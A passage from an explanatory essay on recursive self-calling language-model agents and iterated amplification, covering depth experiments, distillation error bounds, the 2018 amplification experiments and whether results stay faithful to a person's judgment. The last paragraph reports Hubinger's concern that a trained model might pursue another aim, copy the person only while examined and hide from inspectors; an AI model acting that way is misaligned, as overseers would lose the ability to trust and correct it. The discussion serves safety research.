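The other experiment, on Go, is better controlled. On a 4×4 board, a program can work out exactly who wins from any position. Yang and colleagues turned the program's searches into training text for three small models of the same size. The first wrote out the whole search as one long chain of thought. The second, PENCIL, could erase finished work and keep a summary. The third, a recursive model, made a child call for each new position and received only "win" or "lose" in return.

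| Model | Whole search correct, familiar lengths | Whole search correct, longer searches | Most tokens visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

At familiar lengths, all three named the right winner at least 96.5% of the time. However, there are only two possible outcomes, so a model can guess correctly even after a faulty search. When Yang and colleagues also required every move and conclusion in the search to be valid, the scores were 81.6% for chain of thought, 90.6% for PENCIL and 96.9% for the recursive model.

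Accuracy could fall on longer searches because errors accumulate, even if the models still apply the method. If a model gets a whole search right 91.8% of the time, it would get ten such searches in a row right only 43% of the time. For chain of thought, the same calculation gives about 5%. A small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference over a long search. To distinguish accumulated errors from a failure to generalize, researchers would need the accuracy of each step at both lengths.

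### Why a narrow view can help

A parent can leave out something its child needs, as with the missing month in the bicycle example. But a child that sees less also has fewer irrelevant details to distract it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) tested this by training two small models on the same arithmetic and logic problems. One learned from the full record of each calculation, while the other saw only the current subproblem and the answers its own children had returned.

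Both models eventually became nearly perfect on new problems like those in training, but they differed on longer calculations. When the record was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model got 99.6% of the answers right and the other model got 14.2%. When it was more than five times as long, they got 76.4% and 9.7%.

A separate test varied the depth of the calculations. Training problems had up to 10 levels, counting the root, and the deepest group of test problems had at least 22. The recursive model stayed accurate across that range, while the model with the full record became steadily less accurate as depth increased.

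To find out what had gone wrong, the paper added misleading clues to the training problems. In one set, the final answer always matched a number that had appeared deep in the calculation. The model with the full record learned to copy that number. On problems where the two didn't match, it still copied the number 92.7% of the time and got only 7.0% of the answers right. The recursive model didn't have the number in its context at the root, so it had to do the calculation, and it got 87.3% right.

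The paper also proves a guarantee for this kind of model. A model given only the current subproblem must process it the same way wherever it occurs in the tree, so if it has learned to solve a subproblem near the top, it can also solve it 20 levels down. The guarantee covers only subproblems that exactly match those in training. Exact matches are common in modular arithmetic with ten digits, but questions in ordinary language are seldom worded identically, so the guarantee protects a trained research agent much less.

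### Nesting in a single pass

A model has much more trouble when it has to work through several nested levels without writing anything down. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, He (2026) trained small transformers on logical expressions such as "(0 and 1) or 1", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The training expressions had at most five levels of nesting. The model had to give each expression's value with no intermediate steps.

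Accuracy fell towards 50%, the rate for guessing, as expressions were nested more deeply than those in the model's training data. Making an expression longer without nesting it more deeply had much less effect. The correlation between accuracy and nesting depth averaged −0.92 for expressions of the same length, while the correlation between accuracy and length averaged −0.21 for expressions of the same depth.

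He's explanation is that a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can resolve about one level of nesting. Measurements inside the model partly supported this, because the right answers to more deeply nested expressions appeared at later layers. But models with four and eight layers never differed by more than one percentage point, whereas doubling the layers should have helped if their number were the main limit. He suggests that all the models relied on surface patterns, which would make the number of layers less important than what the models had learned.

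He then split the work between two models in a loop. One finds the innermost parts that are ready to solve, and the other replaces each part with its value. In the example, "(0 and 1)" becomes 0, which leaves "0 or 1", and the next round gives 1. At 12 levels of nesting, this method got 66.7% of the answers right, while the model that answered in one pass got 51.8%. When He used the loop without separating the two jobs, accuracy fell to almost zero by eight levels because errors accumulated from round to round.

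He's loop removes one level of nesting per round without any nested calls. A program with a depth of only 1 can therefore solve an expression that is 12 levels deep, so we can't infer how many levels of calls a problem needs from the number of levels in the problem.

### Which tasks use the extra levels

Trained models used deep trees for tasks that divide into smaller tasks of the same form, which can be divided again in the same way. For example, an item's ingredients may need crafting too, and a position in Go leads to further positions. Each node then needs only a short description of its own part, and a model that has learned one kind of division can repeat it at every level. But the root can split a list or transcript into pieces small enough to read and give each to one child, so more levels would add handovers without making the reading easier.

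Web research lies somewhere in between. An agent often can't name the next subquestion until it has answered the last one. The root can handle this without nesting by asking one child, reading the answer, and then asking another, as GPT-5.2 did with the dependent problems in LongCoT-mini. DeepDive's successful runs at the depth limit suggest that nesting may help, but those runs also involved far more searching.

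Even the crafting game doesn't strictly need a deep tree. Both agents could write code that looked up any recipe, so a short program could list everything the target requires and craft it from the bottom up without launching any subagents. A backtracking program can also solve small satisfiability puzzles faster and more reliably than any of these models. Extra levels help a language model because no single context has to hold the whole plan, which matters most when nobody can write the plan as ordinary code.

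Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the original task. A software project might need one agent to find a bug, another to fix it and a third to test the fix, so a model couldn't divide the work the same way at every level. The researchers also trained a separate model for each kind of task. A more direct test would train one model on varied work at depth limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the same total number of steps at each limit.

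## What shallow systems can show about amplification

Even the agents that learned to use ten levels of calls were not examples of iterated amplification. Their training made them better at delegating, whereas distillation is supposed to make a model answer well without delegating. Some writers nevertheless use "amplification" for any program in which a model calls copies of itself.

### Who makes the connection

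Ought made the most direct link between amplification and practical self-calling systems. *Amplification*, a page in its tutorial for programmers, defines amplification as the idea that "agents can make subcalls to copies of themselves". A later step, *Recursive amplification*, is a short program with a depth setting. Above depth 0, before answering a question, the model writes subquestions, answers them, and adds the results to its prompt as background. Ought cites the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, but the program never retrains the model. One exercise asks readers how deep the model would go if nobody set a limit.

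*AGISF Week 4*, a set of notes for a course on AI safety, similarly treats prompting methods that break a task into steps as amplification for modern language models. *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses "Distillation and Amplification" in a different sense. Its model learns from five million records of a larger DeepSeek model at work, so the help comes from a stronger outside model instead of copies of itself.

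Few people seem to claim that shallow programs confirm or refute HCH. Ought's tutorial and the definition behind it don't imply that two levels of calls reproduce HCH. Zhang and colleagues built the RLM to handle long inputs, and call it an "inference-time scaffold", meaning code around a finished model. Gandhi and colleagues present recursive agents as a way to get more from a model by using more computation when it runs.

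Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a forum discussion, a sceptic wondered whether this meant that iteration alone can't amplify language models very far, or even that HCH was never going to work. Another participant replied that such training partly consists of letting a model work something out slowly and then teaching it to do so faster, which is also the purpose of distillation.

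### Three rounds of amplification

A program with one level of calls can still show something about a theory of deep trees, because iterated amplification never runs a deep tree either. According to Christiano and colleagues, the tree only generates training data, with "only a single step of decomposition" in each round. The person consults the current model, and distillation then builds that level of help into the next model.

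A simplified version of one of their tasks shows how the depth accumulates. There are 64 lockers, each containing a slip with a locker number, and every number appears on exactly one slip. A question gives a starting locker and asks which locker someone would reach after following the slips for a given number of steps. The person answering has time to open three lockers, or to ask a model two questions and open one locker. The first model, M₀, imitates the person working alone, so it can follow up to three steps.

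1. In round 1, the person has to follow four steps from locker 12. M₀ reports that two steps from locker 12 lead to locker 40, and that two steps from locker 40 lead to locker 7. The person answers 7. A new model, M₁, learns to give such answers directly.
2. In round 2, the person has to follow eight steps, and asks M₁ two questions about four steps each. M₂ learns from the results.
3. In round 3, the person has to follow 16 steps, and asks M₂ two questions about eight steps each. M₃ learns from the results.

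| Model | Most steps it can follow | Nodes run for each training answer | Depth of the tree it imitates | Nodes in that tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M₁ | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| M₂ | 15 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| M₃ | 31 | 3 | 3 | 15 |

If every model imitates perfectly, M₃ answers as HCH₃ would, although no run ever went below the first level.

Levels learned in training and levels run when the model is used also add together. A depth-2 program whose bottom calls go to M₃ would answer like HCH₅ and could follow 127 steps. One commenter on HCH suggested mixing the two, so that the model answers familiar questions directly and runs another level only for unfamiliar ones. The extra levels would then produce training data where the model most needs it.

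### What a fixed model leaves out

If a company puts M₀ into a depth-1 program and never retrains it, the program can follow only seven steps, however many questions it answers, because its helpers are always M₀. Raising the depth limit to 3 would let it follow 31 steps, but it would then run 15 nodes for every question, whereas M₃ needs one call.

(A root that could write code would get around this by calling M₀ in a loop. That works for lockers because the second half of the route has the same form as the first. The root can't use a loop in place of a better helper when a subquestion is itself too hard for M₀.)

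Training a model on records of recursive runs doesn't necessarily supply the missing distillation step. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on a larger model's runs, and it became better at operating the RLM but still needed the sub-calls. For distillation, they would have had to train it to give the final answer to each original question without making sub-calls.

Recursive Agent Optimization comes closer, because the helpers improve during training along with the root. However, it never requires the model to work without them.

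Distillation also requires a model with enough capacity to learn each new level. Hubinger notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the process reaches HCH only with unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. A finite model has to find shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues expected this, and thought it important that the trained model could solve a problem as a whole, because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient. The drawback is that nobody can inspect M₃'s answer by following a tree of subquestions, since M₃ may not have used one.

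### How imitation errors could build up

Real models don't imitate perfectly. Let eₙ be the highest probability, over all the questions that matter, that Mₙ answers differently from HCHₙ. Suppose that in each round the person asks b questions, and the new model gives a different answer from the amplified person with probability at most ε.

Each of the b answers differs from the one HCHₙ₋₁ would give with probability at most eₙ₋₁. The chance that at least one differs is therefore at most b × eₙ₋₁, whether or not the errors are independent. If none differs, the person sees exactly what they would see in HCHₙ and answers in the same way. The new model can then still fail to copy that answer, so

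eₙ ≤ ε + b × eₙ₋₁

If M₀ also has an error of at most ε, repeating this step gives

eₙ ≤ ε × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ)

The sum in brackets is the number of nodes in a full tree of depth n. Distillation saves the cost of running that tree, but the bound still counts one chance of error for each of its nodes. With b = 3 and ε = 0.001, the bound grows as follows:

| Rounds | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|
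| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.121 |
| 5 | 0.364 |
| 6 | 1.093 |

After six rounds the bound is above 1, which makes it uninformative, because no probability can exceed 1. To guarantee an error below 5% at that point, each model would have to fail at imitation less than once in about 22,000 questions.

This bound is a worst case because it assumes that every wrong subanswer spoils the parent's answer. If the person catches and corrects 80% of the wrong subanswers, the factor of 3 falls to 0.6, and the bound stays below 0.0025 no matter how many rounds follow. Ought reached a similar conclusion without the formula. Amplification has to increase reliability along with ability, because more calls make it more likely that one of them fails.

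The assumption about ε may be too generous, though, because it has to hold for every question in the tree, while developers usually measure average error on a sample. If a model always fails on one question in 1,000, its average error is 0.001, but its error on that question is 1. An amplified person who needs to ask that question in every round will get a wrong answer each time, despite the low average.

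A tree with two subquestions per node and a depth of 99 contains about 10³⁰ people, and 99 rounds of perfect distillation would imitate it. One defender of the method guessed that imperfect distillation might take a hundred times as many rounds. But without error correction, the bound would be useful only if ε were below about 10⁻³⁰, and extra rounds wouldn't help if they added further errors. The defender's hopeful estimate therefore depends on people or models reliably catching mistakes at every level.

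### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the whole loop on five kinds of puzzle. One was the locker problem, with up to 63 steps. In the others, the model had to find the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, sum a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label attached to a group of connected points.

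A hand-written algorithm, H, took the place of the person. It knew how to split each question and combine the answers, and it could look up single facts, such as the number in one locker, which were always correct. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered questions with the help of the current model, X, while the program recorded each subquestion and each combined answer.
2. A second model, H′, learned to predict what H would do.
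3. H′ took over H's role and answered many more questions with X's help.
4. X learned to give those answers directly.

At first, X's answers were random, so H could answer only the questions it could handle alone. X learned these answers, which made it a useful helper for slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeated. The puzzles grew from size 8 to size 64, increasing whenever X matched at least 85% of its training answers. To keep the training targets stable, the program used a running average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one.

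X solved all five kinds of puzzle almost as fast as a model trained by supervised learning on the correct answers, though X never saw the correct answer to any of the full questions. It used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while the amplified training called H only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. This suggests that an expert could need far fewer examples to teach a model how to split problems than to teach it the solutions.

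Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy by depth on the locker puzzle. A question about 63 steps needs four levels of calls before plain lookups are enough. X was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X at once. These two losses are the two terms of the error bound, but here they were small enough for training to continue.

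The network puzzle shows most clearly what retraining adds. When H had to find the first step on a route from x to y, it asked X the same question. It then got a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and used X's distance estimates to choose between the two. In a tree without a depth limit, repeating the question would lead to the endless loop that Richard Kennaway described. With retraining, each comparison improved the answers slightly, and the next version of X started from those improved answers.

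Christiano and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their experiments. H was an algorithm, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up realistic problems or whether a model could learn people's less tidy methods. The training questions already covered every subquestion H would ask, but a designer would have to construct such a set for realistic work. H and the lookups never made mistakes, so the experiments showed that the loop can be stable when only the learned parts are unreliable.

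The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero used search to improve on a network's choice of moves, then trained the network on the improved choices. Its success shows that many rounds of improving and imitating can produce very strong play. But the result of each game provided an outside check on the moves, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks without one.

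Later projects used parts of the design. In OpenAI's book-summary experiment, people trained a model to do each step, but the model still had to run the whole tree for every book. Recursive agents learn to split tasks themselves, usually with an outside check on the final result. Lyu and colleagues point out that even then, the subtasks an agent invents rarely have a correct answer to check against. In the 2018 experiments, H supplied the subquestions, so this problem didn't arise.

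### Does one level of help improve answers?

The case for iterated amplification rests on four claims: one level of help improves answers, the gains continue with depth, the gains survive distillation, and the result stays faithful to the person's judgment. Shallow programs can directly test only the first.

A test of amplification should compare a model with and without helpers, keeping everything else the same, including its tools. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by comparing depth limits of 0 and 1. With helpers, GPT-5 did better on all four tasks, while Qwen3-Coder did better on two and worse on two. Deeper programs add nothing to this test. Trained agents can show whether a model that uses its helpers badly could learn to use them well, as one did on the long OOLONG transcripts.

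Helpers can be less efficient in amplification than in a commercial product. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies working together could be very wasteful and still provide a useful training signal if they did 10% better than one. The copies can also work one after another, so the problem doesn't need parts that can be solved in parallel. A depth-1 program too slow and expensive to sell could therefore still be good evidence for the claim.

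Mixed results are a more serious problem. If help makes answers worse on some tasks, training on those answers will make the next model worse too. Developers can find and exclude these tasks if they have an answer key, but amplification is meant for questions without one. The person would have to recognize from the subanswers alone when not to trust them.

### Do the gains continue with depth?

A depth-1 program with a fixed model can't answer this question. Deeper programs can, but their results so far are mixed and depend on how well the models do each step as well as on depth. EleutherAI, an open research group, had the same difficulty in an experiment that gave a language model nested arithmetic expressions. The model made more mistakes as the nesting increased, and EleutherAI concluded that the individual steps had probably become too complex for it, which is a different problem from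 having too many steps.

A failure at depth 2 doesn't refute HCH, because the arguments for HCH's power assume reliable nodes. A careful person wouldn't make some of the mistakes Wang reported, such as returning code instead of an answer. Even with perfect splits, the earlier three-way tree was only 58% accurate at depth 2 when its nodes were right at least 95% of the time.

Critics can reply that HCH consists of people, and people make mistakes too, as the players in Ought's relay experiment did. Its definition doesn't guarantee reliable nodes, so its supporters need evidence that such nodes can exist for the kinds of questions HCH is supposed to answer. If they blame every failed tree on bad nodes, no experiment could count against HCH.

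Researchers could make the dispute testable by measuring the nodes separately. They would give a model the subquestions from real runs and measure how often it answers them correctly, then how often it combines correct subanswers into a correct result. These two figures predict the accuracy of the whole tree. If the three-way tree scored about 58%, errors at individual nodes would explain its failures. If it scored 30%, something else must have gone wrong, such as a bad split or a detail that a parent left out, and better nodes of the same kind might not help.

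The million-move Hanoi run offers some evidence that very reliable nodes can exist, at least where a program can compare answers exactly and someone has already supplied the strategy. For open questions, HCH also has to find a good way to split the problem. One writer who tried to formalize the theory doubted that it could, because people improve their concepts and their ways of dividing a problem as they learn more, while a node starts fresh with each question. A defender replied that a tree with 10³⁰ people could try so many approaches that it wouldn't need to reason as any one person does. Small experiments can't settle that argument, because no real system could try nearly that many approaches.

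Trained agents are the best evidence that models can use deep trees, but without a comparison of depth limits, they don't show how much the deeper levels contributed.

### Do the gains survive distillation?

A program that never retrains its model provides no evidence about whether training can preserve the gains from self-calling, however deep its recursion goes. It can supply the training data for such a test, though. Developers could run a depth-1 program with M₀, train M₁ on the program's final answers, and then give both M₁ and the program new questions. If M₁ matches the program without calling itself, training has preserved the gains from the first level.

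Next, one could compare a depth-1 program that uses M₁ with a depth-2 program that uses M₀. With perfect distillation, they would give the same answers. Deep untrained programs are therefore useful even if they are too expensive for ordinary work, because their answers show what the distilled model should have learned. For trained recursive agents, a simple first test would be to switch off delegation and see how much of their advantage remains.

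The tasks where shallow programs help most are the least suited to this test. GPT-5 gained most on BrowseComp-Plus, but distillation couldn't let it answer those questions in a single call, because the documents don't fit in its context. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, X read the whole puzzle before answering, although H saw only small parts of it. A fair test needs questions that a model can read in full but can't yet answer well without help.

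*Ask to Distill* (2026) tested repeated distillation from a teacher that stayed the same. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned programming from one with 30 billion over three rounds, and the researchers chose new training questions each round to suit the improved student. The student's best average scores were about 40.5%, 40.8% and 41.0%, and the last two rounds together added only 0.44 percentage points. In amplification, the student would also have replaced the teacher's helpers after each round, and the teacher would have improved. The result shows that repeating the training step isn't enough without a better target, but it doesn't show that amplification would stall.

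### Does the result stay faithful to the person?

Christiano wanted HCH to specify a person's considered judgment, so a system that gives correct answers but ignores that judgment wouldn't serve that purpose. He described versions of HCH that someone could build. In one, a prediction algorithm guesses what the person would say after consulting the same algorithm. In another, a reinforcement learner tries to get the best possible evaluation from a person who can consult the learner. He thought the second could probably be as capable as its underlying learner, but the first probably couldn't match its predictor. He also thought it was unclear whether either would keep reflecting the person's judgment. A more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve their interests.

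Recursive Agent Optimization somewhat resembles the second version, but without the person. A program or another model does the scoring, so even a perfect score would show only that the agents met the scorer's criteria.

Benchmark accuracy has the same limitation. The answer key for OOLONG stays the same whoever is at the root, so a score can't show whose judgment a system follows. Accuracy can even conflict with imitating HCH. If HCH would get a question wrong, a model that gets it right has failed to imitate HCH. This couldn't happen in the 2018 experiments, because H's methods led to the objectively correct answers.

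Christiano and colleagues' example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Helpers could estimate costs, delays and the effects on different groups of passengers. Suppose they find that one design is 10% cheaper and the other gives a poor district more reliable service. Two careful people could accept all of this and still choose differently. A faithful system would have to make the choice that the person it amplifies would make, and there would be no answer key to check that choice against.

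A person at the root doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which people helped by a language model answered factual questions better than people or the model alone. People who got a question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. People could have achieved part of this gain through the simple strategy of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

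That strategy raises accuracy without any real checking, and it fails once the questions are too hard for the person to know any of the answers. In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants research a model's answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. These results come from simple methods of checking and may not hold for more elaborate ones. But if the person in an amplified system accepts every subanswer in this way, the final answer mostly reflects the model, and distillation then trains the next model on that answer.

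Researchers could test faithfulness by giving two people with known, different priorities the same model and the same transport question, then comparing each system's answer with what that person concludes after long study. A depth-1 program is enough to show whether the answers still reflect the people's different priorities after one level of help. A deeper program would show whether they still do when copies of each person's model write the subquestions, and retraining would show whether they still do after distillation. If both systems give the same answer although the people disagree, the model's own preferences have probably replaced theirs.

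Agreement in such a test still wouldn't prove that a trained model is safe. Hubinger separates whether HCH itself would have good aims, which depends on the people in it and how they work, from whether training produces a model that really tries to imitate HCH. A model could learn some other aim and copy the person only while being examined. Hubinger proposes that a person, with the previous model's help, inspect each new model's internal workings as well as its answers, but warns that a deceptive model might be able to hide from an inspector stronger than itself.
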